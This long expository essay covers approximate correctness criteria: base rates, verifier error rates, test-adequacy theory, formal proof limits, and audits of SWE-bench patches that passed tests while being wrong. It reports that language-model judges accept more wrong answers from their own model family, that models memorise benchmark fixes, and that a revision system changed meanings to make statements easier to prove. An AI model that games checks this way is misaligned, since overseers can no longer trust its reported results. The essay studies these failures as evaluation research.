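A necessary criterion is enough for rejecting bad outputs. Every correct sorting program returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2, so a program that returns anything else has a fault. Passing such a test shows much less. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI systems in economic theory, notes that when a checker fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made failed. Passing the checker isn't strictly necessary for validity either, since it sometimes flags sound claims, for example for lacking generality that the result doesn't need, so a person has to look into each objection.

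Someone who wants to accept only good outputs needs a sufficient criterion, which may also reject many good ones. The compiler for the programming language Rust uses such a criterion. Rust allows either several parts of a program to read a piece of data or one part to change it, but not both at once. The compiler rejects any program it can't confirm follows this rule. Brown University's *RefCell&lt;T&gt; and the Interior Mutability Pattern*, from an edition of the Rust manual, explains that the compiler may therefore reject a correct program. That inconveniences the programmer, but if the compiler accepted programs that broke the rule, nobody could trust its guarantees. Those guarantees cover only what the compiler checks, so a program that follows the rule can still give wrong answers.

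One-sided criteria can also bound a success rate. Sunehag shows that a system meets its goal at least as often as it passes a sufficient test, and at most as often as it passes a necessary one. If 60% of its outputs pass the sufficient test and 75% pass the necessary test, between 60% and 75% are valid.

### Accept, reject and undecided

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 pass the sufficient test and 250 fail the necessary one. A grader can accept the 600 and reject the 250. An expert then needs to review only the other 150, whose validity the tests can't determine.

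An approximate criterion is more useful when it leaves fewer cases undecided. No cases are left undecided when Kreisel's squeezing argument succeeds, but nearly everyone is in Smith's example of tallness.

An undecided output can also go to a later automatic check. If a Rust programmer is sure that some code follows the rule but can't get the compiler to accept it, they can have the program check the rule while it runs and stop if the code breaks it.

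Rough set theory, a branch of mathematics, covers this three-way division. For example, a bank might know only each loan applicant's income and number of past defaults. It can't distinguish between applicants with identical records, so it has to treat them as a group. The bank can safely accept a group if everyone in it would repay, and safely reject a group if nobody would. A mixed group is undecided. These records therefore give the bank an exact criterion only if no group is mixed.

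In practice most groups are mixed, so a bank that required certainty would decide almost no cases. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao proposed two thresholds on the probability that a case is good. According to the University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, the thresholds reflect how much of each kind of error the user will tolerate, and are derived from the costs of the possible decisions.

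The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) works through the example of a bank that can approve an application, refuse it or review it further. A review costs 5 units if the applicant is safe and 10 if the applicant is risky. The bank refuses applicants whose probability of being safe is at most 28.6%, and reviews those between 28.6% and 94.7%. If correct decisions cost nothing, these thresholds imply a cost of 100 for approving a risky applicant and 30 for refusing a safe one.

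The upper threshold is the point where approval and review cost the same on average. If π is the probability that the applicant is safe, this happens when

100(1 − π) = 5π + 10(1 − π)

which gives π = 90/95, or about 94.7%.

### Which error costs more

False acceptance is the worse error for a robot that might carry out a dangerous instruction. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a robot that can execute, defer or refuse an instruction, and sets the penalty for executing an unsafe one at 20 units. When an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only if the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the operator set the penalty at 200, the same formula would raise the threshold to 198/199, or about 99.5%, even though the robot's confidence in the instruction would be unchanged.

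With a spam filter, false rejection is usually worse than false acceptance. If the filter lets an advertisement through, the reader deletes it in a second, but if it blocks a real message, the reader may miss a job offer. A good filter therefore lets doubtful messages through.

When rejected outputs are revised, false rejections can also lead to wrong outputs being accepted. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, study a system that translates informal arguments into a formal language, checks each translation and revises those that fail. The system keeps a translation once it passes every check. But if a check wrongly rejects a correct translation, the system may revise it into an incorrect one that passes. Although a check only rejects translations, adding one can therefore increase the number of incorrect translations the system accepts.

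Xu and colleagues prove a limit on this increase, assuming that the extra check doesn't alter the sequence of drafts. Let c be the share of problems on which the system returned a correct translation that passed before the check was added, and let f be the share of those translations that the new check rejects. The share of problems that end with a wrong translation passing can then rise by at most c × f. If c is 80% and f is 5%, the rise is at most 4 percentage points.

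### The base rate

A nearly exact criterion can accept mostly invalid outputs when valid ones are rare, as discussed under Goodhart's law. Suppose a criterion accepts every valid output and 1% of invalid ones. The share of accepted outputs that are valid then depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are valid.

| Out of 100,000 outputs | Half are valid | One in 1,000 is valid |
|---|---|---|
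| Valid outputs accepted | 50,000 | 100 |
| Invalid outputs accepted | 500 | 999 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are valid | 99% | 9% |

The same criterion is close to exact in use on the easy task and misleading on the hard one. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds that an accepted output is valid = odds before the test × (t / f)

Here t is the share of valid outputs that the criterion accepts, and f is the share of invalid ones. In the example t/f is 100, so a pass raises the odds that an output is valid from 1:1 to 100:1 on the easy task, but only from 1:999 to 100:999 on the hard one. For 99% of accepted outputs on the hard task to be valid, the criterion could accept only about one in 100,000 invalid outputs.

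*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Human graders judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get an answer accepted, and 49% where it needed five to eight. The base rate may explain only part of this pattern, since the verifier's error rate may differ between easy and hard problems.

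Generating more outputs doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a system keeps trying until something passes, its chance of ending with a correct answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. For a limited number of attempts, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) multiplies that share by the chance that anything passes. On the hard task above, a system that makes 100 attempts has a 67% chance of getting something accepted, but only a 6% chance of submitting a valid output. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of submitting a valid output reaches 9%, and further attempts won't raise it.

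The criterion is still useful as a filter. An expert who wants the 100 valid outputs can read 1,099 candidates instead of 100,000 without missing any. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) combined AI screening with expert review in this way. They started with 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They classified 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature.

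*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that the 13 include both new solutions and results of literature searches, and that the 700 were labeled open in the database, though nobody had independently confirmed every label. For these reasons, 13 in 700 should not be taken as the base rate for proofs.

### When the error rates change

The calculation treats 1% as a fixed property of the criterion, but an error rate also depends on the outputs being tested, so it may no longer apply if they change. For example, a test that catches 99% of beginners' mistakes may miss most of an expert's.

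Lu and colleagues found this when they had language models judge answers to problems from nine datasets. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose solutions resembled its own. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A strong model that has proved reliable at judging other models' answers may therefore accept too many of its own wrong answers.

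A check's value can also vary with the material. When Xu and colleagues removed a check on the chain of reasoning, along with the errors it reported, results got worse on a set of formal mathematics problems but not on a set of arguments in everyday language.

A defender can reply that users should measure the error rates on the outputs they actually receive, and measure again when the source of those outputs changes. This is reasonable when changes are slow or easy to notice. It works less well when a system learns from the criterion's results, because its outputs then change in response to the criterion.

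A better reply is available when someone can prove that a criterion never accepts an invalid output. For example, a correct proof checker accepts only valid proofs, no matter who wrote them or how rare valid proofs are.

### When errors repeat

Another remedy is to check each accepted output again. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 10 of the 999 false acceptances on the hard task. About 91% of the outputs that passed both checks would then be valid.

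But repeating a check that passes 1% of invalid outputs helps only if its errors vary between runs. If each invalid output has an independent 1% chance of passing each time, repetition soon removes nearly all of them, but if the same 1% pass every time, repeating the check won't remove any of that 1%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* allows for both by giving each output its own probability of acceptance. Suppose we run a verifier nine times on an answer and take the majority verdict. A wrong answer with a 10% chance of passing each time will almost certainly fail, and one with a 90% chance will almost certainly pass. Repetition makes the verdict more consistent, but it can still be wrong.

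Errors do cluster in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests language models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every output in their task's test set, good or bad. In one batch, such checkers made up about a third of the 222 tested. The average false rejection rate is therefore far too low for those tasks and too high for most of the others. Retrying after a rejection will never succeed if the checker rejects everything.

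Adding different checkers doesn't remove the errors they share. If half of the 999 false acceptances come from a blind spot that all the checkers share, even a hundred more checkers can't raise the valid share of accepted outputs above about 17%. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the system proposing a proof and the system checking it accept as true. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver, which should reduce shared errors but can't rule them out.

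In some cases mathematicians can prove that repetition works. Cryptographic software finds large primes by picking random odd numbers and testing them. One test, based on a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, picks a random whole number a between 1 and n and accepts n if aⁿ⁻¹ − 1 is divisible by n. Every prime passes, but so do some composite numbers. Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, pass for every a that shares no prime factor with them. If all the prime factors of a Carmichael number are large, it passes for almost every a, and repeating the test hardly helps.

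The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and has no such blind spot, because every odd composite number fails it for at least three-quarters of the possible choices. A composite therefore has less than one chance in a trillion of passing 20 independent rounds. About one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime, so when candidates are drawn at random from these, at most about one accepted number in three billion is composite. The criterion isn't sufficient, but its errors are too rare for that to matter in practice.

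### What a user needs to know

Before relying on an approximate criterion, a user needs to know how often it accepts invalid outputs, how often it rejects valid ones, the base rate, and what each error costs. Accepting an output because it passed, without further review, is worthwhile when

odds before the test × (t / f) > cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection

On the hard task above, accepting is worthwhile only if a false rejection is at least ten times as bad as a false acceptance. On the easy task, accepting is worthwhile unless a false acceptance is more than a hundred times as bad as a false rejection.

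These figures are hardest to measure when valid outputs are rare, which is also when they matter most. Suppose that 1.1% of outputs pass a criterion that never rejects a valid one. If the criterion accepts exactly 1% of invalid outputs, about one output in a thousand is valid, but if it accepts 1.1% of them, none are valid. To measure a rate near 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the user would need to test the criterion on about 38,000 outputs already known to be invalid. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the user would need about 300,000 invalid outputs, and the criterion would have to reject all of them.

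Measuring false rejections is laborious too. If one output in a thousand is valid, finding 100 valid ones means judging about 100,000 outputs by some other method. That effort makes sense only if evaluators will then apply the criterion to many more outputs from the same source.

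## Whether tests and specifications can settle correctness

If we can prove that a criterion is exact, we don't need to measure its error rates. Computer scientists have looked for such proofs since the 1970s, mainly for criteria that judge programs. Programs are harder to judge than lists. A sorted list is valid exactly when it is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input. A sorting program is valid only if its output meets that criterion for every possible input list, and a grader can run it on only some of them.

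A program can pass every test and still be invalid for two reasons. It may violate its specification on an input that nobody tested, or it may meet its specification on every input and still be useless because the specification doesn't describe what the person wanted. Programmers can sometimes rule out the first problem by proving that the program meets its specification. A proof can't rule out the second, because it can only relate one formal statement to another, and a person's intention isn't a formal statement.

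### Testing every input

Exhaustive testing can settle correctness when a program has few possible inputs. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so a program that adds two of them has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. If the program's answer depends only on the two numbers, passing all these tests is both necessary and sufficient for it to be correct. Such a program is a counterexample to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim, quoted by Zhu, Hall and May in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence".

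For 64-bit numbers, the same program has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million computers, each checking a trillion pairs a second, would need about 11 trillion years to check them all.

Testers can try a random sample instead, but it is likely to miss rare faults. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly, because a table inside the chip was missing five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion. A billion random tests would have had roughly a 90% chance of missing it.

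### When one set of tests proves a program correct

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out when a smaller set of tests is as good as testing every possible input. They studied test criteria, which are rules about which sets of inputs make a thorough test, such as "run every line of the program at least once." A success criterion, by contrast, is a rule for judging whether an output passes.

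Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their definitions in logical notation. Write OK(d) when the program gives the right output for the input d. The program passes a set of test inputs T if OK(t) holds for every t in T. For a given program, a test criterion C is:

- **reliable** if the program passes every test set that meets C or fails every one;
- **valid** if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, it fails at least one test set that meets C.

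Goodenough and Gerhart proved that if C is both reliable and valid, and the program passes a single test set that meets C, then the program is correct on every input. If the program were wrong on some input, it would fail some test set that meets C, because C is valid. Because C is reliable, the program would then fail every test set that meets C, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

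A program that should square a whole number but doubles it instead is right for 0 and 2 and wrong for every other number. The criterion "test 0, 2 or both" is reliable but not valid, because the program always passes. "Test any one whole number" is valid, because the program fails on 3, but not reliable, because the program passes on 2. "Test any one whole number greater than 2" is both valid and reliable, because the program fails on every such number.

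The example also shows why running every line of a program isn't enough. Testing this program on the number 2 runs its only line without exposing the fault. Goodenough and Gerhart used examples to show that even following every path through a program doesn't usually make a test reliable.

According to Zhu and colleagues, Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand objected in 1980 that reliability and validity aren't independent, because every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion C isn't valid, the program contains an error that no test set meeting C exposes. The program then passes all those test sets, which makes C reliable. If the program is correct, every criterion is both reliable and valid, since there is no error to miss.

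Whether a criterion is both reliable and valid depends on which errors the program contains, and testers don't know that in advance. Editing the program can also change the answer. Suppose the programmer replaces 2x with x·|x|, which gives the right square for positive numbers but the wrong sign for negative ones. The criterion "Test any one whole number greater than 2" was both reliable and valid for the old program, but it is no longer valid because the new program passes every such test.

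### Why no procedure can always find the right tests

Call a test set decisive if any program that passes it must be correct. More exactly, a set is decisive for a particular program when that program can't both pass the tests and be wrong elsewhere. (Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, call such a set "reliable", which is a different use of the word.)

A decisive test set always exists, and it never needs more than one input. If the program is wrong, any input on which it fails will do, and if it is correct, any input at all will do. But choosing the input this way requires already knowing whether the program is correct, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

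William Howden proved in 1976 that no computable procedure can find, for every program, a finite set of tests that settles whether the program is correct. Zhu and colleagues restate this result as showing that no computable criterion meets both of Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements. It holds because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same output, which itself follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

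No procedure can supply a decisive test set for every program, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. For any program Q, let program A return 0 for every whole number n, and let program B run Q for n steps and return 1 if Q has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. Both A and B always finish, and they agree on every input exactly when Q never stops. If a procedure could supply a decisive test set for B, with A's output as the correct answer, we could run B on those few inputs to find out whether Q ever stops. If B returned 0 every time, Q would never stop, and if it returned 1 at least once, Q would have stopped.

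As with Rice's theorem, a procedure may still work when the tester knows something about the program.

### Buying certainty with an assumption

Suppose the tester can see from the squaring program's code that it computes a polynomial of the form ax² + bx + c. Two different polynomials of this form can agree on at most two inputs, so passing tests on any three different inputs, such as 0, 2 and 3, would prove the program correct. Passing them wouldn't prove correctness if the program might compute x·|x|, which isn't a polynomial.

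Martin (1976), in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, proved more generally that if a program and its correct version both belong to a known finite set of programs, some finite set of tests can determine whether they are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs in the set, so squaring the number of programs only doubles this limit.

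Bergadano and Gunetti turn the idea into a method. The user describes a finite set of alternatives to the program, including mistakes that seem likely. The computer looks for an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far, then for an input on which the two differ, and adds that input to the tests. It repeats this until every remaining alternative is equivalent to the program. The resulting tests are decisive if the set of alternatives contains a correct program and the computer can always determine whether two programs in the set are equivalent. Their implementation can't always determine this, so it tries inputs for a limited time and then stops.

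Tsun Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* covers only program control structures that a finite-state machine can describe. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them in response to inputs. A turnstile, for example, is locked until someone inserts a coin and unlocked until someone walks through. If testers know an upper limit on the number of states in the program, they can write a finite set of input sequences that exposes any fault in how it moves between them. But a faulty turnstile that unlocks for good after a thousand pushes in a row has about a thousand extra states, so testers who assumed there were at most four might miss the fault.

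Each of these methods combines a finite set of results with an assumption that covers infinitely many inputs. Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the inputs into groups on which the program is either always right or always wrong, so that one test per group would be enough. Most of the support for the program's correctness then comes from assuming that the groups are uniform, which the tests don't check. Bougé concludes that this kind of testing is a special case of proof. Running the tests is the calculable part, but someone must also prove that passing them is enough, which no test run can do.

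In practice, testers rarely prove that second part. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers turned from ideal criteria to usable approximations after Howden's result. In mutation testing, for example, testers plant small faults in a program and count how many the tests detect. The count measures how thorough the tests are against faults like the planted ones. In 1997, Zhu and colleagues wrote that nobody knew exactly how satisfying any such criterion related to the correctness of the program that passed.

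### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether OK(d) holds. Testers call whatever decides this an oracle. The oracle for sorting is exact and takes little compute, but Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that most industrial testing has no automatic oracle, so people check the outputs by hand.

In 1982 Weyuker called a program non-testable if nobody can determine the right output, or if determining it would take too much effort. Such programs are common in scientific computing, where people write a program because they don't know the answer. For example, the ten-trillionth digit of π has one correct value, but the only way to check a program that reports it is to carry out another enormous computation.

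One of Weyuker's suggestions was to write a second program independently and compare the two programs' outputs. The comparison misses any mistake that both programs share. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different students had written to the same specification. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

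Another approach is to check a relation that correct outputs must satisfy. Someone who doesn't know the sine of an angle x still knows that it must equal the sine of π − x. Barr and colleagues call such tests partial oracles. Satisfying the relation is necessary but far from sufficient, since a program that returns 0 for every angle also satisfies it.

### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, without anyone knowing the outputs in advance. One example is a proof about a program that sorts lists of numbers. The program leaves an empty list unchanged. For any longer list, it sets one number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and puts the number back just before the first larger one, or at the end if there is none.

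The program is right for the empty list. Suppose it is right for every list of some length, and give it a list with one more number. It sets one number aside and sorts the rest correctly. It then reinserts that number after all the numbers that are no larger and before all the larger ones, so the result is in ascending order. The result is also a rearrangement of the input, because the program puts back the number it removed. Since the program is right for lists of length 0, it is also right for length 1, then length 2, and so on. It always finishes, because each step works on a shorter list.

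Programmers can prove in a formal language that a program meets its specification and have a proof checker confirm every step. But they may fail to find a proof for a program that is correct. Having a checked proof is therefore sufficient for meeting the specification, but not necessary.

### What proofs found that tests had missed

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied formal proof to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. An AI system reads a problem description and writes a patch, a set of code edits. It succeeds if the edited code passes tests that it never sees. For each task, Ma and colleagues used AI agents to write a formal specification, translate the known fix into a language that proof tools can handle, and prove that the fix meets the specification.

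In one task, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram because it calculates the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point level with each of its four sides. As with the specification for sorting, neither condition is enough alone. A box that is far too large can still meet the first condition, and a box of zero size around a single point meets the second but leaves out the other points.

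When a fix calls a function that it doesn't change, the proof doesn't cover that function's code and relies instead on an axiom, a short statement of what the function does. Ma and colleagues tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs. They also required each specification to accept the known fix and to reject both the original faulty code and most copies of the fix with one small deliberate mistake. Other AI agents then looked for correct code that the specification would reject and incorrect code that it would accept.

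They next had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, attempt the tasks. With no extra help, its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks, or 425 of the 500. An AI auditor then wrote new tests for those patches. A new test counted against a patch only if the patch failed it and the reference patch, the one in the benchmark, passed it. After this audit, 58.2% of tasks still counted as solved. The audit had overturned 134 patches, which is 26.8% of all 500 tasks and about 32% of the patches that had passed every hidden test. (Ma and colleagues describe the 26.8% as a share of the passing patches, but their own totals give the higher figure.)

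The audit measures correctness by agreement with the reference patch, so it can reject a valid alternative. If a problem report doesn't specify how to handle an empty file, one patch might return nothing and another might report an error. The person who reported the problem might be happy with either, yet the auditor could write a test that only the reference patch passes. The auditor may also miss differences between the patches, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake they share. The true share of bad patches among the 425 could therefore be lower or higher than 32%.

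Ma and colleagues also tried giving the model a specification or asking it to write one. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three proof tools.

| What the model worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check | The stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem report alone | 85.0% | 58.2% | Audit against the reference patch |
| A formal specification it wrote itself | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof against its own specification |
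| A supplied specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | Audit against the reference patch |
| A supplied formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof against the supplied specification |

A correct formal specification raised the model's score a good deal. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the model scored 88.2% when told only that, so most of the gain came from the rest of the specification.

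Ma and colleagues also conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing tests and being correct, since a gap of 17.8 points remained with structured English. But the two conditions face different checks, which makes the comparison less clear. The audit counts any difference it finds from the reference patch, while a proof rules out only behaviour that the specification forbids. A patch could fail the audit and still pass the proof if it differs from the reference in a way the specification doesn't cover.

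When the model wrote its own specification, nearly every patch that passed the tests also came with a proof, but the model solved no more tasks than before. These proofs were of little use because the model had chosen what to prove. In a separate experiment, AI auditors accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little. The model typically described some of the relevant functions correctly but left out others that the repair also needed, so a program could meet the specification and still not fix the problem.

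The auditors also rejected 92% of the model's specifications on tasks it failed to solve, compared with 51% on tasks it solved. This doesn't show that the bad specifications caused the failures, because a hard problem could lead to both.

### From the specification to what someone wanted

If a programmer specifies sorting only as "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns the empty list meets the specification, and the proof takes a line or two. A proof checker would be right to accept the proof. The fault is in the specification, which the checker takes as given.

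Xu and colleagues, whose system translates informal arguments into a formal language, build this limit into their definition of correctness. A translation x is correct when

R(x) = V(x) ∧ M(x)

where V(x) means that the proof tool accepts x, and M(x) means that x preserves the meaning of the original. The tool settles V(x) and has no bearing on M(x). Take the claim that if n² is even, then n is even. A careless translation might read "if n² is even and n is even, then n is even". The tool would accept a proof at once, because the translation assumes what it was supposed to prove.

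Xu and colleagues use a language model to check whether each symbol in a translation stands for something in the source, whether each formal statement means the same as the sentence it translates, and whether every claim in the source appears in the translation. They break the question of meaning into these smaller ones instead of comparing each translation with a reference, because one argument can have many good translations.

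Xu and colleagues' system kept any revision that got further with the proof tool, even when the language model had flagged new problems. They traced some changes of meaning to this rule. A system can get a proof by making the statement easier, and the proof tool can't detect that the meaning has changed.

They also could not measure M(x) directly, so they scored the finished translations with the same language model that had written them. The scoring used the source text and was separate from the revision process, but the model may still miss errors it made when translating.

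One could write a second, simpler specification of what people want and prove that the first agrees with it. This can expose mistakes, but someone then has to ask whether the second is right. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informally stated intention. The squeezing argument has the same limit, because its two links to the informal notion depend on judgement.

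### A fault that a proof allowed

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on many random C programs.

When compiling for PowerPC processors, CompCert sometimes produced an instruction to move a memory address by −44,432 bytes. The instruction has 16 bits for this number, so it can't go below −32,768. The proof relied on a formal description of the processor that left out this limit, because the developers assumed that the next program in the chain, the assembler, would catch any number out of range. The assembler did catch this one, so the user got an error message instead of a program that misbehaved. The proof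 was correct for the processor as described, but the description didn't match any real PowerPC.

The same tests are good evidence of what the proof achieved. The Utah team used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no translation errors in the part the proof covered. They found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested.

Faults in verified software seem to occur mostly in the parts that the proofs don't cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The causes included wrong assumptions about the network or the operating system, mistakes in the specifications and faults in the tools that checked the proofs.

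### What it costs to close each gap

Closing the first gap by proof has taken a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Designing and writing its roughly 8,700 lines of C took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including building the tools. The proof still assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct.

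AI systems may be making proofs much easier to produce. In *SWE-Proof*, they wrote the specifications and most of the proofs for all 500 tasks, though a typical fix changes only two functions and 14 lines. Ma and colleagues then tried a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes average nine functions and 146 lines. Their method worked with all three proof tools on 242 of the 266 Python tasks. It failed with every tool on 22, mostly because those patches only rename or move code, while this kind of specification describes what code does. But the agents could see the correct patch when they wrote each specification, so the results tell us more about the effort needed to verify a known solution than about tasks nobody has solved yet.

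To close the second gap, someone must judge that the specification describes what they want. The reliability of that judgement depends heavily on the specification's length. Most people could check the two conditions for sorting in a minute. The seL4 specification runs to thousands of lines, and few people can tell whether each line is right.

People can also test a specification on examples, as Ma and colleagues did with faulty code that it should reject. This catches many mistakes but misses those that the examples don't expose, which is the problem proofs were supposed to remove.

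Barr and colleagues mention the view that a human oracle is correct by definition, because correctness is that person's own assessment. This is reasonable for some tasks. Someone who wants a histogram that shows all their data can look at the plot and say whether it is what they wanted. But they can look at only so many plots, and need a specification for the rest.

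## How often criteria in use accept bad outputs and reject good ones

Most people who grade programs have neither a proof nor time to inspect every output, so they rely on tests and hope errors are rare. Auditors measure the error rate by rechecking a criterion's past verdicts with a more careful method. Many of these audits concern SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python repair tasks on which Ma and colleagues tried formal proof.

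The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with tests written by the projects' own developers. Some of those tests rejected correct patches, so in 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Tuzikov (2026), in *RoboBugBench*, notes that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests, but that they looked only for tests that reject valid patches. The reviewers did not measure how often the tests accept invalid ones.

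### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches from three AI tools, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed.

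They then used PatchDiff, their method for having a language model write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be valid, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under one setting it also rejected ordinary points. The patch fixed this by skipping the check under that setting, so SymPy would then also accept imaginary coordinates, which none of the benchmark's tests used.

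From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting all the undecided patches as correct. If the undecided patches were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes mistakes that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed.

In a larger audit with stricter tests, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on the benchmark. A language model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote faulty versions of each fix that still passed, and then more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

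Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but some of these verdicts are questionable. One task, as they summarise it, was only to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches passed the original tests but failed a new one in which the password was stored as a number instead of text. Handling numeric passwords was arguably never part of the task.

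They also read 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. Logic errors accounted for 47 and incomplete fixes for 35. But they had no category for valid patches that the new tests wrongly rejected, so we can't tell from this sample how many there were.

The number of false acceptances that auditors find also depends on how thoroughly they check. An earlier set of extra tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Ma and colleagues' audit rejected about 32% of one model's passing patches. Chenglin Li and colleagues, whose result Tuzikov cites, found that 77% of the tasks (not patches) had at least one incorrect patch that passed.

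Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare 33 studies in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* and decline to calculate an overall rate, because the studies start from different patches and use different rules for judging a patch wrong.

### Correct patches that fail

Auditing only passing patches can reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. To look for false rejections, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

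In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show the declared types of variables. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before any diagrams are checked.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one SymPy patch fixed three problems with a single function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

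The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks they judged faulty, at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Both percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't show how many valid patches the tests rejected.

These false rejections can favour a model that has seen the developers' fix over a better programmer who hasn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning identified the Django version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or descriptions from memory.

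OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately examined each of the same tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

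A broken task can cause false rejections if its tests are too strict or its requirements are unstated, and false acceptances if its tests cover too little. The two reviews differed most on poor coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%.

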